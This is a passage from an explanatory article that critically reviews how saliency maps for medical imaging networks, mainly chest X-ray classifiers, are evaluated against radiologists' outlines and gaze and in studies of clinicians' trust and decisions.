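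Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most puzzling case. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969 (1 is perfect), yet Grad-CAM's peak landed on the device in only 35.7% of the images. The map may be too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may recognise the kind of patient who has one. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that overlap cannot distinguish a bad map from a bad network. Their "nightmare scenario" is rejecting a sound network because of a bad map.

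They released some of the images and outlines as CheXlocalize, which researchers still use. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses this dataset and the same two measures to test a classifier with a built-in explanation.

Arun and colleagues measured how well saliency maps overlap with radiologists' outlines, and also ran tests of the network. They applied eight saliency methods to networks that detect pneumothorax or pneumonia, and scored how well each map separated the pixels inside the outlines from those outside. Their simplest baseline was a single fixed map, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data.

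| Map | Pneumothorax ↑ | Pneumonia ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, significantly beat the average outline on either task. The average outline does not depend on the patient or the network.

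XRAI then failed the weight randomisation test on both datasets, while Grad-CAM passed on both. For a method to pass, Arun and colleagues required its maps from the trained and randomised networks to be less alike than maps of two different patients usually are. XRAI still depended on the network to some extent, because its overlap with the outlines was significantly better with trained weights. Its maps may have stayed similar because the region boundaries come from the image.

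Two further tests compared maps from separately trained networks, one using networks of the same design and the other using networks of different designs. None of the eight methods passed every test. The comparisons between networks are the least convincing tests, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and accurate maps would then differ. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease if doctors need to know where it is. This is sensible, but such a network doesn't explain the classifier.

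*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, which covers brain tumours and COVID-19, also reports that random masks sometimes did better than established methods on one of its two quantitative tests.

### Radiologists' gaze

Radiologists' eye movements are another human standard for judging saliency maps. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each examined while dictating a report. It compared every map with the average gaze of four radiologists, using the fifth radiologist's gaze as a benchmark. The comparison also included a plain outline of the lung area.

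People usually look at the same parts of any chest X-ray, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues added a corrected score. This score is a saliency map's correlation with gaze on the same X-ray, minus its correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays.

| Map | Correlation with gaze | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lung area | 0.637 | −0.187 |
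| Grad-CAM, ordinary CNN | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, CNN with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

Without the correction, the lung outline did as well as a radiologist. With it, Grad-CAM matched the radiologist on a network with attention gates, which are learned masks that strengthen some regions of the feature maps. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does.

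That reading is generous, because random noise would score about zero, and 0.028 and 0.029 are both close to that. On a second corrected measure, where chance is 0.5, the radiologist scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM 0.529. The best Grad-CAM maps were also averages over all 14 labels, so they don't explain any one diagnosis. Averaging probably produced the best maps because radiologists check for every possible abnormality.

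More recent work uses gaze as training data. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) pretrains a vision-language model on radiologists' eye movements. In 41 X-rays that five radiologists each read, their gaze paths had average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, which the article attributes to routines the radiologists learned in training. Some of the agreement may come simply from the common layout of chests, as the lung outline's score suggests.

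*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) also trains a model with gaze data, then shows Grad-CAM maps that highlight the usual sites of pneumothorax and tuberculosis. It takes the maps as a sign that the model's attention matches expert diagnostic reasoning, but an average outline would also highlight those sites.

### Effects on doctors

Much of the evidence from doctors consists of ratings. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. All 100 came from X-rays the network had classified correctly, so the ratings don't show whether the maps would have exposed a mistake. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, a method whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights in their original test.

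*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found seven studies of medical imaging. Four reported that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of these studies, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another review, lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, among the factors that affect how clinicians use explanations.

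Few of these studies measure clinicians' decisions. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors per 912 images to about one), and they read roughly 25% faster. But they always used the maps on the second reading, so they may have remembered the images or benefited from a second look. The maps may also have helped just by pointing at a suspected tumour, regardless of how the network had found it.

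A better comparison shows doctors the network's prediction in both conditions and adds the saliency map in only one. Sayres and colleagues used this comparison in 2019 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. According to Arun and colleagues, the doctors performed no better with the maps added than with the prediction alone.
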